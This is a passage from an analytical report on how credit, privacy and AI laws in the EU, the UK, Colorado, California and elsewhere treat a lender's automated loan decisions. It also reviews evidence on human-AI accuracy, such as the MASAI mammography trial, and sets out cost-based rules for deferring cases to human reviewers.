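But there are two good replies to Crenshaw. First, the lender knows roughly how many refusals the score caused (about 260) but not which ones, and a refused applicant knows even less. Only the lender can run a blind comparison, so it makes sense for the lender to bear the burden of proof. Second, the act covers outputs that meaningfully alter how a decision is made, which can happen even if the result stays the same. The presumption seems reasonable as long as a company with good evidence can rebut it. The second lender has such evidence about its decisions on average, but would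 still have to connect it to the individual refusal.

The Department seems to have listened to some of the concerns. In August it offered two possible standards, and the legal blog Byte Back (2026) judged that the second would make it easier for companies to avoid the act. According to Crenshaw, the October draft used the second. Speakers still disagreed at the public hearing on 26 October, with some supporting the presumption and others asking for a standard based on actual reliance (Legal 500, *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate*, 2026).

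The Department adopted final rules in November 2026. The lender should work from their wording, not the October draft, including on whether the presumption applies and what rebuts it. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the final rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in financial services. A second model that decided which late payers get a repayment plan could therefore also fall under the act.

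Colorado has no broad exemption for consumer loan data like California's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) notes that the act applies to various data sets that California's rules exempt. A creditor that already sends federal credit notices doesn't have to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal notice contains what Colorado requires, but this doesn't exempt the model from the act. A bank should still check the act for other exemptions, since those also limit what the rules cover.

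### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems using a list of purposes. The list includes systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The lender's model is on the list whether an underwriter reads every file or none.

Article 6(3) of the act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome. This can apply if the system:

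- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The lender's model profiles every applicant, so it remains high-risk. A tool that only checked whether an applicant had attached three payslips could qualify, but a language model that read the payslips and described the applicant's finances as "precarious" probably couldn't, even if the lender called its text a summary. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document why it applies and register the system.

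The European Commission says in draft guidelines that human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. This fits with Article 14 of the act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. If human oversight removed that status, the requirement would no longer apply to any system that met it.

### Software that advises clinicians

US law on medical software uses a different test, which doesn't apply to credit. If software that gives recommendations to a clinician meets several conditions, it isn't a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. One condition is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation when she diagnoses or treats a patient. This exclusion doesn't cover software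 that analyses medical images.

The test concerns what the software lets the clinician do, whereas the ICO looks at what the reviewer actually does. Software could still be unregulated even if a hospital's doctors accept every recommendation without reading the reasons it provides. An opaque model doesn't qualify for the exclusion, however carefully a doctor considers its output. Time also matters. In 2022 guidance that it has since revised, the FDA reasoned that a clinician who has to act urgently may not have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation.

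If a similar rule applied to loans, a bare figure of 14% would fail it, however conscientious the underwriters were.

### The lender under each regime

The table below covers the regimes that apply to credit. For each regime, it assumes that the lender built its own model and that all 10,000 applications in the month came from the place the regime covers.

| Regime | 8,000 approvals | 2,000 recommended declines | Does the 2% override rate matter? | Duties begin |
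|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so the lender needs one of the three exceptions | The same for every file without real human involvement | As a clue to whether underwriters read the files | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, generally allowed with safeguards | The same for every file without meaningful involvement | As a clue | February 2026 |
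| California's regulations | Mostly exempt for personal loans | Mostly exempt for personal loans; otherwise covered if the underwriter fails the three-part test | As a clue, and only outside the exemption | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered, including files that underwriters read carefully | Very little | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk system | High-risk system | No | 2 December 2027 |

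In Europe, approvals count as decisions just as refusals do, because getting a loan also has legal and financial effects. The lender therefore can't leave its approvals, which are 80% of its decisions, out of its compliance work, even though few successful applicants will complain.

The override rate matters most under the tests of real involvement, but even there it proves little by itself. The 40 overturned declines show that underwriters have the authority to disagree and sometimes use it. The ICO expects meaningful involvement in each decision, though, so those 40 don't change the status of a refusal whose file nobody read. The override rate could be 2% whether the underwriters read all 2,000 files or only about 270, and the blind comparison couldn't rule out the lower figure. If they read them all, no outcome is solely automated, but if they read only 270, about 1,730 refusals are.

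In Colorado, raising the override rate to 10% would change little. Refusals would fall from 1,960 to 1,800, and the model would still have recommended all of them. Under the AI Act, the override rate does not affect the classification.

The rules differ on fraud checks, such as software the lender might use to reject applications flagged as possible fraud. Colorado excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision, and the AI Act leaves fraud detection out of its credit category. But Article 22 has no such exception, and the AP fined Uber partly for automatic suspensions over suspected fraud. A lender that used Colorado's definition to identify its automated decisions would therefore overlook its fraud checks.

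### What could still change

As of December 2026, the ICO's criteria and the Commission's view of high-risk systems both come from drafts and could still change. Neither draft binds a court, and the underlying statutory tests apply regardless. The lender should check for final versions before relying on the details.

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22. PPC Land describes the proposal as turning an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that a company may make a decision by automated means alone even if a human could have made it. This would help the lender with its approvals, because somebody could argue today that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for the loan contract if an underwriter could have made it. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different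 under the new text. That may be true, but Uber would still have had to satisfy one of the conditions, and the proposal had not been adopted when the AP announced the fine.

In Colorado, enforcement may start later than the duties themselves. The AI company xAI sued the state's attorney general in April 2026 over the earlier law, and the court's order also covers the law that replaced it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the attorney general will not investigate or sue over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, so the deadline falls in the second half of December. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that xAI may not file.

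The lender must still comply from 1 January 2027. The order restrains only the attorney general, and anti-discrimination claims don't depend on this act. Postponing the work in the hope that the injunction succeeds would be risky.

### Which test gives better incentives?

If the rules cover only solely automated decisions, a lender has an incentive to add a person to the process, and the cheapest way to do that is to have the person sign without reading the files. Signing 2,000 declines a month takes just over three hours at six seconds a file, about 133 hours at four minutes, and about 667 hours at twenty minutes. If a regulator checks only for a signature, the lender can avoid the rules with just over three hours of work a month.

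The ICO's criteria and California's three-part test are meant to remove that bargain. They work only if somebody can tell a three-hour review from a 133-hour one, but the lender's privacy notice will describe both in the same words. The ICO's recruitment work suggests that companies often misjudge their own reviews, even when they aren't trying to cheat.

Under an influence test, a lender gains nothing from token reviewers, because it owes applicants the same notices with or without them. Crenshaw objects that the test also removes the incentive to have genuine reviewers. This is partly right, since a lender that spends 667 hours a month on careful review has the same duties towards refused applicants in Colorado as one that spends three hours. But careful review has other benefits, such as turning away fewer good customers, and the lender needs trained reviewers anyway for applicants who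 ask for reconsideration.

The more serious drawback of an influence test is that it creates paperwork for far more tools, including many that do little harm. The second lender, whose score makes very little difference to decisions, has the same paperwork as the first. Companies can also try to avoid the test by changing what the tool produces. Colorado excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, so a vendor might replace the score with a paragraph that strongly implies what the underwriter should do. The exclusion shouldn't cover a paragraph that contains an inference about the applicant, but an inference is harder to spot than a number.

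How broad the test should be depends on what it triggers. If Colorado's law covers a tool unnecessarily, the company sends some unneeded notices, but if Article 22 does, the company may have to stop using the tool or find an exception. A low threshold therefore makes more sense for a duty to inform people than for a prohibition, so Colorado's lower threshold and the EU's higher one seem roughly right.

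## Decide whether a person must or should take the decision

Most laws that apply to the lender let it automate decisions under certain conditions. A few rules on other subjects require a person to make the decision. None of these rules covers consumer loans, but they show which decisions lawmakers have kept for people, and one of them may well apply to the lender as an employer.

### What the law reserves to people

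Since 23 October 2026, Italian employers that use AI have not been allowed to base final employment decisions solely on automated processing. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), this rule, in Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179, covers decisions to hire someone and to change or end their employment, including disciplinary measures and performance assessments. A human must make these decisions effectively and independently, and the employee can't waive this requirement. The GDPR is weaker here because it allows a solely automated decision if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that breach the Italian rule are void, so a worker dismissed by software alone would legally still be employed.

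The rule excludes recruitment and candidate selection, even when a candidate fails to reach the next stage. If an employer interviews five out of 10,000 applicants, a person must choose among the five, but the decree doesn't require a person to decide on the other 9,995. This is a large gap, since the ICO found that many British employers were probably making automated decisions at this stage. Article 22 of the GDPR should still protect these candidates. It lets a member state authorise automated decisions if the law includes safeguards, but leaving candidate selection out of a stricter rule doesn't look like an authorisation.

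California's rule concerns health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may do so. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

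The act doesn't clearly reserve approvals for a professional. One sentence requires a professional for every "determination of medical necessity", which could include a favourable one, but it refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications. The act probably lets software approve a request but not refuse it as medically unnecessary. It also doesn't reserve refusals on other grounds, such as a policy that excludes the treatment. The insurer normally has five business days to decide, or at most 72 hours if the patient's health is under imminent and serious threat, so it can't leave requests waiting until a doctor is free.

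State senator Josh Becker said he wrote his bill on the use of AI in denying health claims because an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs" (The Almanac, *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims*, 2024). The Illinois General Assembly passed a similar bill, *IL HB2472*, which allows only a "clinical peer" to make an adverse determination of medical necessity, even if the insurer uses an algorithm in its review.

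In Canada's federal government, whether a person must make a decision depends on how much harm the decision can do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels. Level I impacts are minor and easy to reverse, Level II impacts are moderate and usually short-term, Level III impacts are high and hard to reverse, and Level IV impacts are very high and irreversible. In the directive's 2023 version, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene.

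The directive binds federal departments, not companies. It applies to systems that support a decision as well as those that make one, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives résumé screening as an example. Canada therefore covers this stage of hiring, which Italy leaves out, but requires a human to make the final decision only if the system reaches Level III.

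A department finds its system's level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Systems that score above 50% of the maximum reach Level III, where a human must make the final decision. Another 41 questions concern mitigation, such as consultations and data quality, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 points (53%) reaches Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points (45%), so the department may automate the decision.

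Good consultations and data checks can remove the need for a person, which seems odd because they don't make the decision any easier to reverse. The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question, so a department that knows little about its system's risks may get a lower level than one that has studied them.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 draft of the amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the line between Levels II and III. The draft added that people can override the system's decisions even at the lower levels, and that at the higher levels they review its output "for accuracy and appropriateness". Departments should check the current wording before relying on either version.

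None of these rules requires evidence that the person decides better than the system. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, makes the related argument that EU law doesn't do enough to address the quality of human oversight. Whether the rules make sense depends on why the person is involved.

### Reasons to keep a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three American law professors, list nine roles in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may play in an automated process:

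- Corrective: she catches errors and bias, or adapts the decision to unusual circumstances.
- Resilience: she takes over or shuts the system down when it fails.
- Justificatory: she gives reasons that make the decision more legitimate.
- Dignitary: she protects the dignity of the affected person, who may object to being handled by a machine alone.
- Accountability: she is somebody to hold liable or blame.
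- Stand-in: her presence is meant to show that human values had a place in the process.
- Friction: she slows the process down.
- Warm body: the role preserves a human job.
- Interface: she helps other people use the system.

They argue that lawmakers often require a human without specifying the role, and so don't ensure that the person can perform it. The same person may suit one role but not another. An underwriter who signs every decline after six seconds with the file slows the process slightly and can be blamed for mistakes, but she corrects almost none of them.

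Four reasons matter most for the lender. One is accuracy, which is the reason Becker gives and the only one that experiments can test directly. The other three would still apply even if the model made fewer mistakes than any underwriter.

Accountability requires a person who can answer for the decision and had enough control over it to deserve the blame. California's act partly meets this requirement by making an insurer that refuses care give the treating physician the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. But naming a professional isn't enough if she had little control over the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails, which protects the company that designed or bought it. If the lender gives underwriters six seconds a file and then disciplines one of them for a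 wrongful refusal, it is making that underwriter a scapegoat.

Being heard means the affected person can put her case to somebody who has to consider it. A person can look at the file without this happening, as with the lender, whose applicants never speak to the underwriters. *Human Review of Automated Decision* reports that some groups regard human review as a right, and that a European charter on AI in the courts would let people have their case heard by a competent court on request. Ji criticises much of the research on human oversight for focusing on whether the judge, doctor or recruiter still exercises good judgement. Ji thinks it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it.

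Judgments of value concern what the organisation should aim for. Suppose the lender chose its 9.1% threshold because it loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on average when one borrower in eleven (9.1%) defaults. This calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. Making the model more accurate wouldn't settle whether to include that harm, so a person has to decide. That person can decide once for all applicants, when the lender sets the threshold. A person needs to make a value judgment in each case only if cases raise different questions of value, as when a caseworker considers whether to waive a debt out of compassion.

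### Does a person make the decisions more accurate?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests the common assumption that a human and an AI system together will do better than either alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons between a combination and whichever of the two had done better alone.

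On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The difference was small, at −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. AI therefore usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about accuracy would on average have done better still by using the more accurate of the two alone.

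The average hides a large difference, depending on who was better to begin with:

- When people alone beat the AI, combining them gained 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.
- When the AI alone beat people, combining them lost 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

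A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule correct answers. Human-AI combinations also did worse at decisions than at creating content, where the average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating content.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments predate today's language models, so the results are out of date on AI performance. Many participants were also not professionals in the task. Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored better alone slightly favours the single decider, because the better score is partly luck. But these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between +0.46 and −0.54.

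#### Trials with language models in medicine

Several trials have tested doctors with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 hardly improved the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

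Later trials were more encouraging. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 physicians on what to do next for a patient, which involves more judgement than naming the disease. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a custom version of GPT that compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and pointed out disagreements. The 70 clinicians averaged 82% to 85% with it, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first, and 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

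A better arrangement made the doctors much more accurate, but none of these trials showed that doctors using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. Written cases probably favour the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down what matters. A doctor in a clinic has to work out what to ask and notice signs such as shortness of breath.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on almost 40,000 visits to Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. This suggests that AI helps clinicians with actual patients. The study had no group treated by AI alone, so it can't show how much the clinicians contributed.

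Gathering the information can matter more than analysing it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Given the full scenario, the models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group, partly because they didn't give the models important details. The participants were laypeople, so the result doesn't apply to doctors, but it shows that people using a model can do much worse than the model alone.

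All of these trials used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) hints at how much this matters. On the cases from the 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, and GPT-4 alone had 42%. OpenAI's next-generation model, o1-preview, scored more than 80% alone. The comparison did not include physicians using o1-preview, who might also have done far better. But if AI systems improve faster than people learn to work with them, adding a person will more often reduce accuracy.

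#### What the person knows that the system doesn't

On accuracy, the best reason to have a person decide is that she has information the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists' diagnoses improved when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Seeing the AI's prediction didn't help on average, because they gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had already seen in the image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. The Swedish MASAI trial also divided the work, using AI to help determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

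The lender can check whether its underwriters add anything like this, because it lends to the 40 applicants a month whose declines they overturn. A default loses ten times what a good loan earns, so these loans make money only if at most three of the 40 borrowers default. The model puts each borrower's risk of default above 9.1%, so by its estimates at least 3.6 would default on average. To make money, the underwriters therefore have to pick applicants who are safer than the model estimates. One month is far too short to tell whether they do, but a year would provide 480 such loans, with a break-even point of 43 defaults.

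If the overturned declines lose money, the underwriters make the lender's decisions less profitable. The lender may still have one of the other reasons to keep the underwriters.

### If the person is less accurate

Some people think a person shouldn't have to take the decision when the system is more accurate alone, at least where mistakes hurt the affected person. If a hospital's system gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right and a doctor using it gets 84, then requiring the doctor means six more patients in every hundred get a wrong diagnosis. That requirement would be hard to defend as a safeguard for patients. Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that such a right is hard to justify, and that people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Human deciders also often treat similar cases differently.

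The other side replies that average accuracy doesn't settle who may decide. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn, and that no machine is. A model that predicts loan defaults very well can still be the wrong basis for a decision if other outcomes matter too. And a system that is right 90% of the time may make most of its errors on a small group, such as patients with a rare condition, who would gain a lot from having a doctor decide even if the average patient wouldn't.

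I think both sides are partly right, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks once the reasons are separate. —

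## Divide the cases between the system and its reviewers

An organisation can let a system decide some cases and pass the rest to a person under a stated rule, a practice known as *deferral*. The lender already does this by issuing approvals automatically and sending recommended declines to an underwriter. But it never worked out whether those are the files where an underwriter's time is most useful.

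### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule is to send a case to a person when review would reduce the expected loss by more than the review costs. The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

Suppose a default costs the lender 4,000 and a repaid loan earns it 400. These figures are illustrative, but they keep the ten-to-one ratio behind the lender's 9.1% threshold. If an applicant defaults with probability p, the loan earns 400(1 − p) − 4,000p on average, which is positive when p is below the threshold.

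The model's recommendation can turn out wrong on either side of the threshold:

- Below 9.1%, the model approves. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 4,000, so the expected loss from a wrong decision is 4,000p.
- Above 9.1%, the model declines. If the applicant would have repaid, the lender misses out on 400, so the expected loss is 400(1 − p).

Suppose a review costs 40 and removes 30% of this expected loss, after subtracting any new mistakes the underwriter makes. Reviewing an approval saves money if 0.3 × 4,000p is more than 40, so p must be above 3.3%. Reviewing a decline saves money if 0.3 × 400(1 − p) is more than 40, so p must be below 66.7%. The lender should review every applicant with p between 3.3% and 66.7% and let the model decide the rest.

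A review saves the most, about 109, for an applicant at the 9.1% threshold. It saves only 12 for one at 1% or 90%.

The range depends heavily on how much of the expected loss the reviewers remove. If they remove only 10%, a review saves at most about 36, which is less than it costs. They have to remove at least 11% before the lender should send them any files on these grounds.

If there aren't enough underwriters to review every file in the range, they should review the ones where a review saves the most. Suppose they only have time for reviews that save at least 80. The range then shrinks to between 6.7% and 33.3%, the same range as if a review cost 80. If some files take much longer than others, the lender should compare the savings per minute of review.

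### From the reject option to learning to defer

Computer scientists call the simplest version of this rule the *reject option*. C. K. Chow analysed it in a 1957 paper on character recognition and again in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard form, in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the case on has a fixed loss c, less than 0.5. If the most likely answer has probability q, giving that answer has an expected loss of 1 − q. The machine should therefore pass the case on whenever q is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it should answer only when q is at least 0.9.

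Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every case passed to a person, whatever that person then does with it. For the lender, this would mean assuming that a review costs 40 and the underwriter is never wrong. Reviews would then save more than they cost for every applicant whose risk is between 1% and 90%. The lender's actual range is narrower because its underwriters remove only 30% of the loss.

*Learning to defer* also models where the human makes mistakes. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model that either predicts or passes the case to an expert, and that adapts to that expert. The system should defer if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking.

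Suppose two applicants both have a 12% risk of default, so the expected loss from declining either one is 352. One runs a seasonal café. The underwriters are good at judging such businesses, so a review removes half the loss and saves 176. The other is a salaried employee, and the underwriters know hardly anything about this applicant that isn't already reflected in the model's score, so a review removes only 5% of the loss and saves about 18. Although the two scores are identical, only the café owner's file is worth reviewing.

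A more recent system, described in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), also learns which expert should handle a case and what information to buy for that expert, taking into account the fees for the expert and the information. In a variant from *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the model makes no recommendation where it estimates that experts consistently agree, and specialises in the remaining cases. This is nearly the opposite of giving people the hardest cases. It makes sense if the experts agree because they know something that the data leaves out, though they might also agree because they share a prejudice.

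The lender would struggle to use most of this. To learn where its underwriters err, it needs to know who would have repaid, and it never finds that out for the people it refuses. The estimates would also go out of date as underwriters left or gained experience. The lender is probably better off with the plain rule, plus a few exceptions for types of applicant that evidence shows its underwriters judge well.

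### The rule automates the most confident refusals

Under the plain rule, the model alone decides two groups of cases. Applicants below 3.3% get their loan and are unlikely to object. Applicants above 66.7% are refused without human review, which is the kind of decision the legal protections mainly address.

This happens because the rule counts only the lender's losses. The likelier a default, the less the lender expects to lose by refusing, so the less a second look is worth to it. The lender could add the applicant's losses. If it valued the harm to a good customer whom it refuses at 1,000, a wrongful refusal would cost 1,400 instead of 400, and reviewing declines would pay up to about 90%. (To be consistent, it would also have to raise its approval threshold to about 26%, which would be a much bigger change to its business.)

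But this only moves the limit, and software would still refuse an applicant at 95%, who has as much interest in being heard as an applicant at 20%. If the lender wants a person to answer for every refusal, it has to require that separately.

A common way to do so is to approve automatically and let only a person decline. California's rule for health insurers comes close to this. To see what it would cost the lender, suppose its 10,000 monthly applicants are spread as follows:

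| Model's estimate | Applicants | Average risk | Saved per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.3% | 5,000 | 1.5% | 18 |
| 3.3% to 9.1% | 3,000 | 6% | 72 |
| 9.1% to 66.7% | 1,600 | 25% | 90 |
| Above 66.7% | 400 | 80% | 24 |

The next table compares three rules, with twenty minutes per review:

| Rule | Reviews | Hours | Saved | Cost of reviews | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review wherever it pays | 4,600 | 1,533 | 360,000 | 184,000 | 176,000 |
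| Approve automatically, decline only by a person | 2,000 | 667 | 153,600 | 80,000 | 73,600 |
| Review wherever it pays, plus every decline | 5,000 | 1,667 | 369,600 | 200,000 | 169,600 |

Requiring a person to make every decline cuts the review workload by more than half compared with reviewing wherever it pays, but it leaves the lender 102,400 a month worse off. Of that, 96,000 comes from no longer reviewing the riskier approvals. The other 6,400 is the net cost of having a person consider the 400 most confident declines, or 16 per applicant. The rule does conflict with the legal protections, but resolving the conflict costs this lender little.

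The bigger problem is that the reviews may not be good enough. Overturning a decline gains the lender at most 400. Its underwriters currently overturn 40 of 2,000, so the reviews save at most 16,000 a month and cost 80,000. To save 153,600, underwriters would have to overturn at least 384 declines, or 19%, even if every one of those borrowers repaid. In the blind comparison they approved only 15%. An overturn rate of 30% therefore looks optimistic unless the underwriters get new information, such as from a phone call with the applicant. At a rate of 10%, having a person decide every decline would lose 28,800 a month, or about 14 per declined applicant. The lender may well consider that a fair price for a safeguard, but it should know the cost when it decides.

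The rule also needs a definition of "favourable". If an applicant asks for 10,000 and the software offers 4,000 at a higher rate, the lender has partly refused her, so a person should consider her case too. In the EU, automatic approvals must still fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

### A real division of cases: the MASAI trial

Breast cancer screening is the best-tested example of dividing cases by risk score. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) used an AI system to choose which mammograms needed a second reader.

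*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the whole trial population. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

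| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers detected with 44% fewer readings, and almost the same number of false alarms.

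Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The latest results are from January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported a rate 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That range rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. It doesn't establish a decrease, because the difference between 82 cancers with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance. The headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" on Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is therefore a bit too strong. There is better evidence that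 screening itself caught a larger share of cancers with AI (80.5%) than without (73.8%).

The score sorted the examinations well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported in an interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, that 208 of the AI group's 244 cancers were among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, or about one cancer for every 14 women. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 women. As in the lender's calculation, a second reviewer of those cases would have had very little left to find.

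The radiologists didn't always follow the score, either. The system flagged the riskiest 1.2% of examinations, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Lång and colleagues counted readings but didn't measure the time saved. The Straits Times reported in *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the economic analysis was still under way. Many Swedish regions have already begun using the method, according to Lund University. England launched a larger trial at 30 sites in November 2026 (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*).

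#### What MASAI can't show about loans

MASAI varied the number of human readers between one and two, so it didn't test whether software can safely decide the low-risk cases alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone was non-inferior at detecting cancer in that trial (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The review advises against pooling the two trials because they addressed different questions.

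MASAI also used the AI both to choose the number of readers and to mark suspicious areas. The marks may account for much of the gain in detection, but the design can't separate the two effects. All the results come from mostly experienced radiologists in one Swedish programme, using one AI system and one manufacturer's machines.

Three further differences matter for a lender:

- A woman whom a radiologist recalls by mistake has more tests, which usually correct the mistake. An applicant whom the lender refuses by mistake gets a letter.
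- The cancer registry shows which women developed cancer after a clear result, so the researchers could count misses in both groups. No registry records who would have repaid a loan they never got.
- The reduction in workload came from dropping second readings. The lender has only one underwriter per file, so it can save time only by having nobody read some files.

### How the division goes wrong

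#### Badly calibrated probabilities

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 5% of the applicants it gives a 5% chance of defaulting will default. Chow's rule assumes true probabilities, which are usually unknown. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule does poorly if the estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes instead of a single one.

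Suppose the model estimates a 3% default risk for applicants whose true risk is 6%. The lender approves them without a review, although each review would have saved 72 at a cost of 40. The lender can detect the error once the loans have run long enough. If the estimate were right, 1,000 such loans would produce about 30 defaults, and rarely more than 41, so 60 would be a clear warning.

However, this check can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the 1,000 borrowers are 900 salaried people with a true risk of 2% and 100 self-employed people with a true risk of 12%. They would produce 18 and 12 defaults, or 30 in total, so the model would look perfectly calibrated. Yet the lender would have approved 100 people whose risk was above its own threshold without anyone reviewing them. The lender should therefore run the check separately for any group where it has reason to doubt the model.

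Above 9.1%, the lender can barely check calibration because it makes hardly any loans there, and underwriters hand-picked the few it does make. Lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants with a 25% risk would provide some evidence, but would lose about 70,000 on average. The 66.7% limit therefore relies on risk estimates that the lender hasn't tested, which is another reason to have a person decide the declines.

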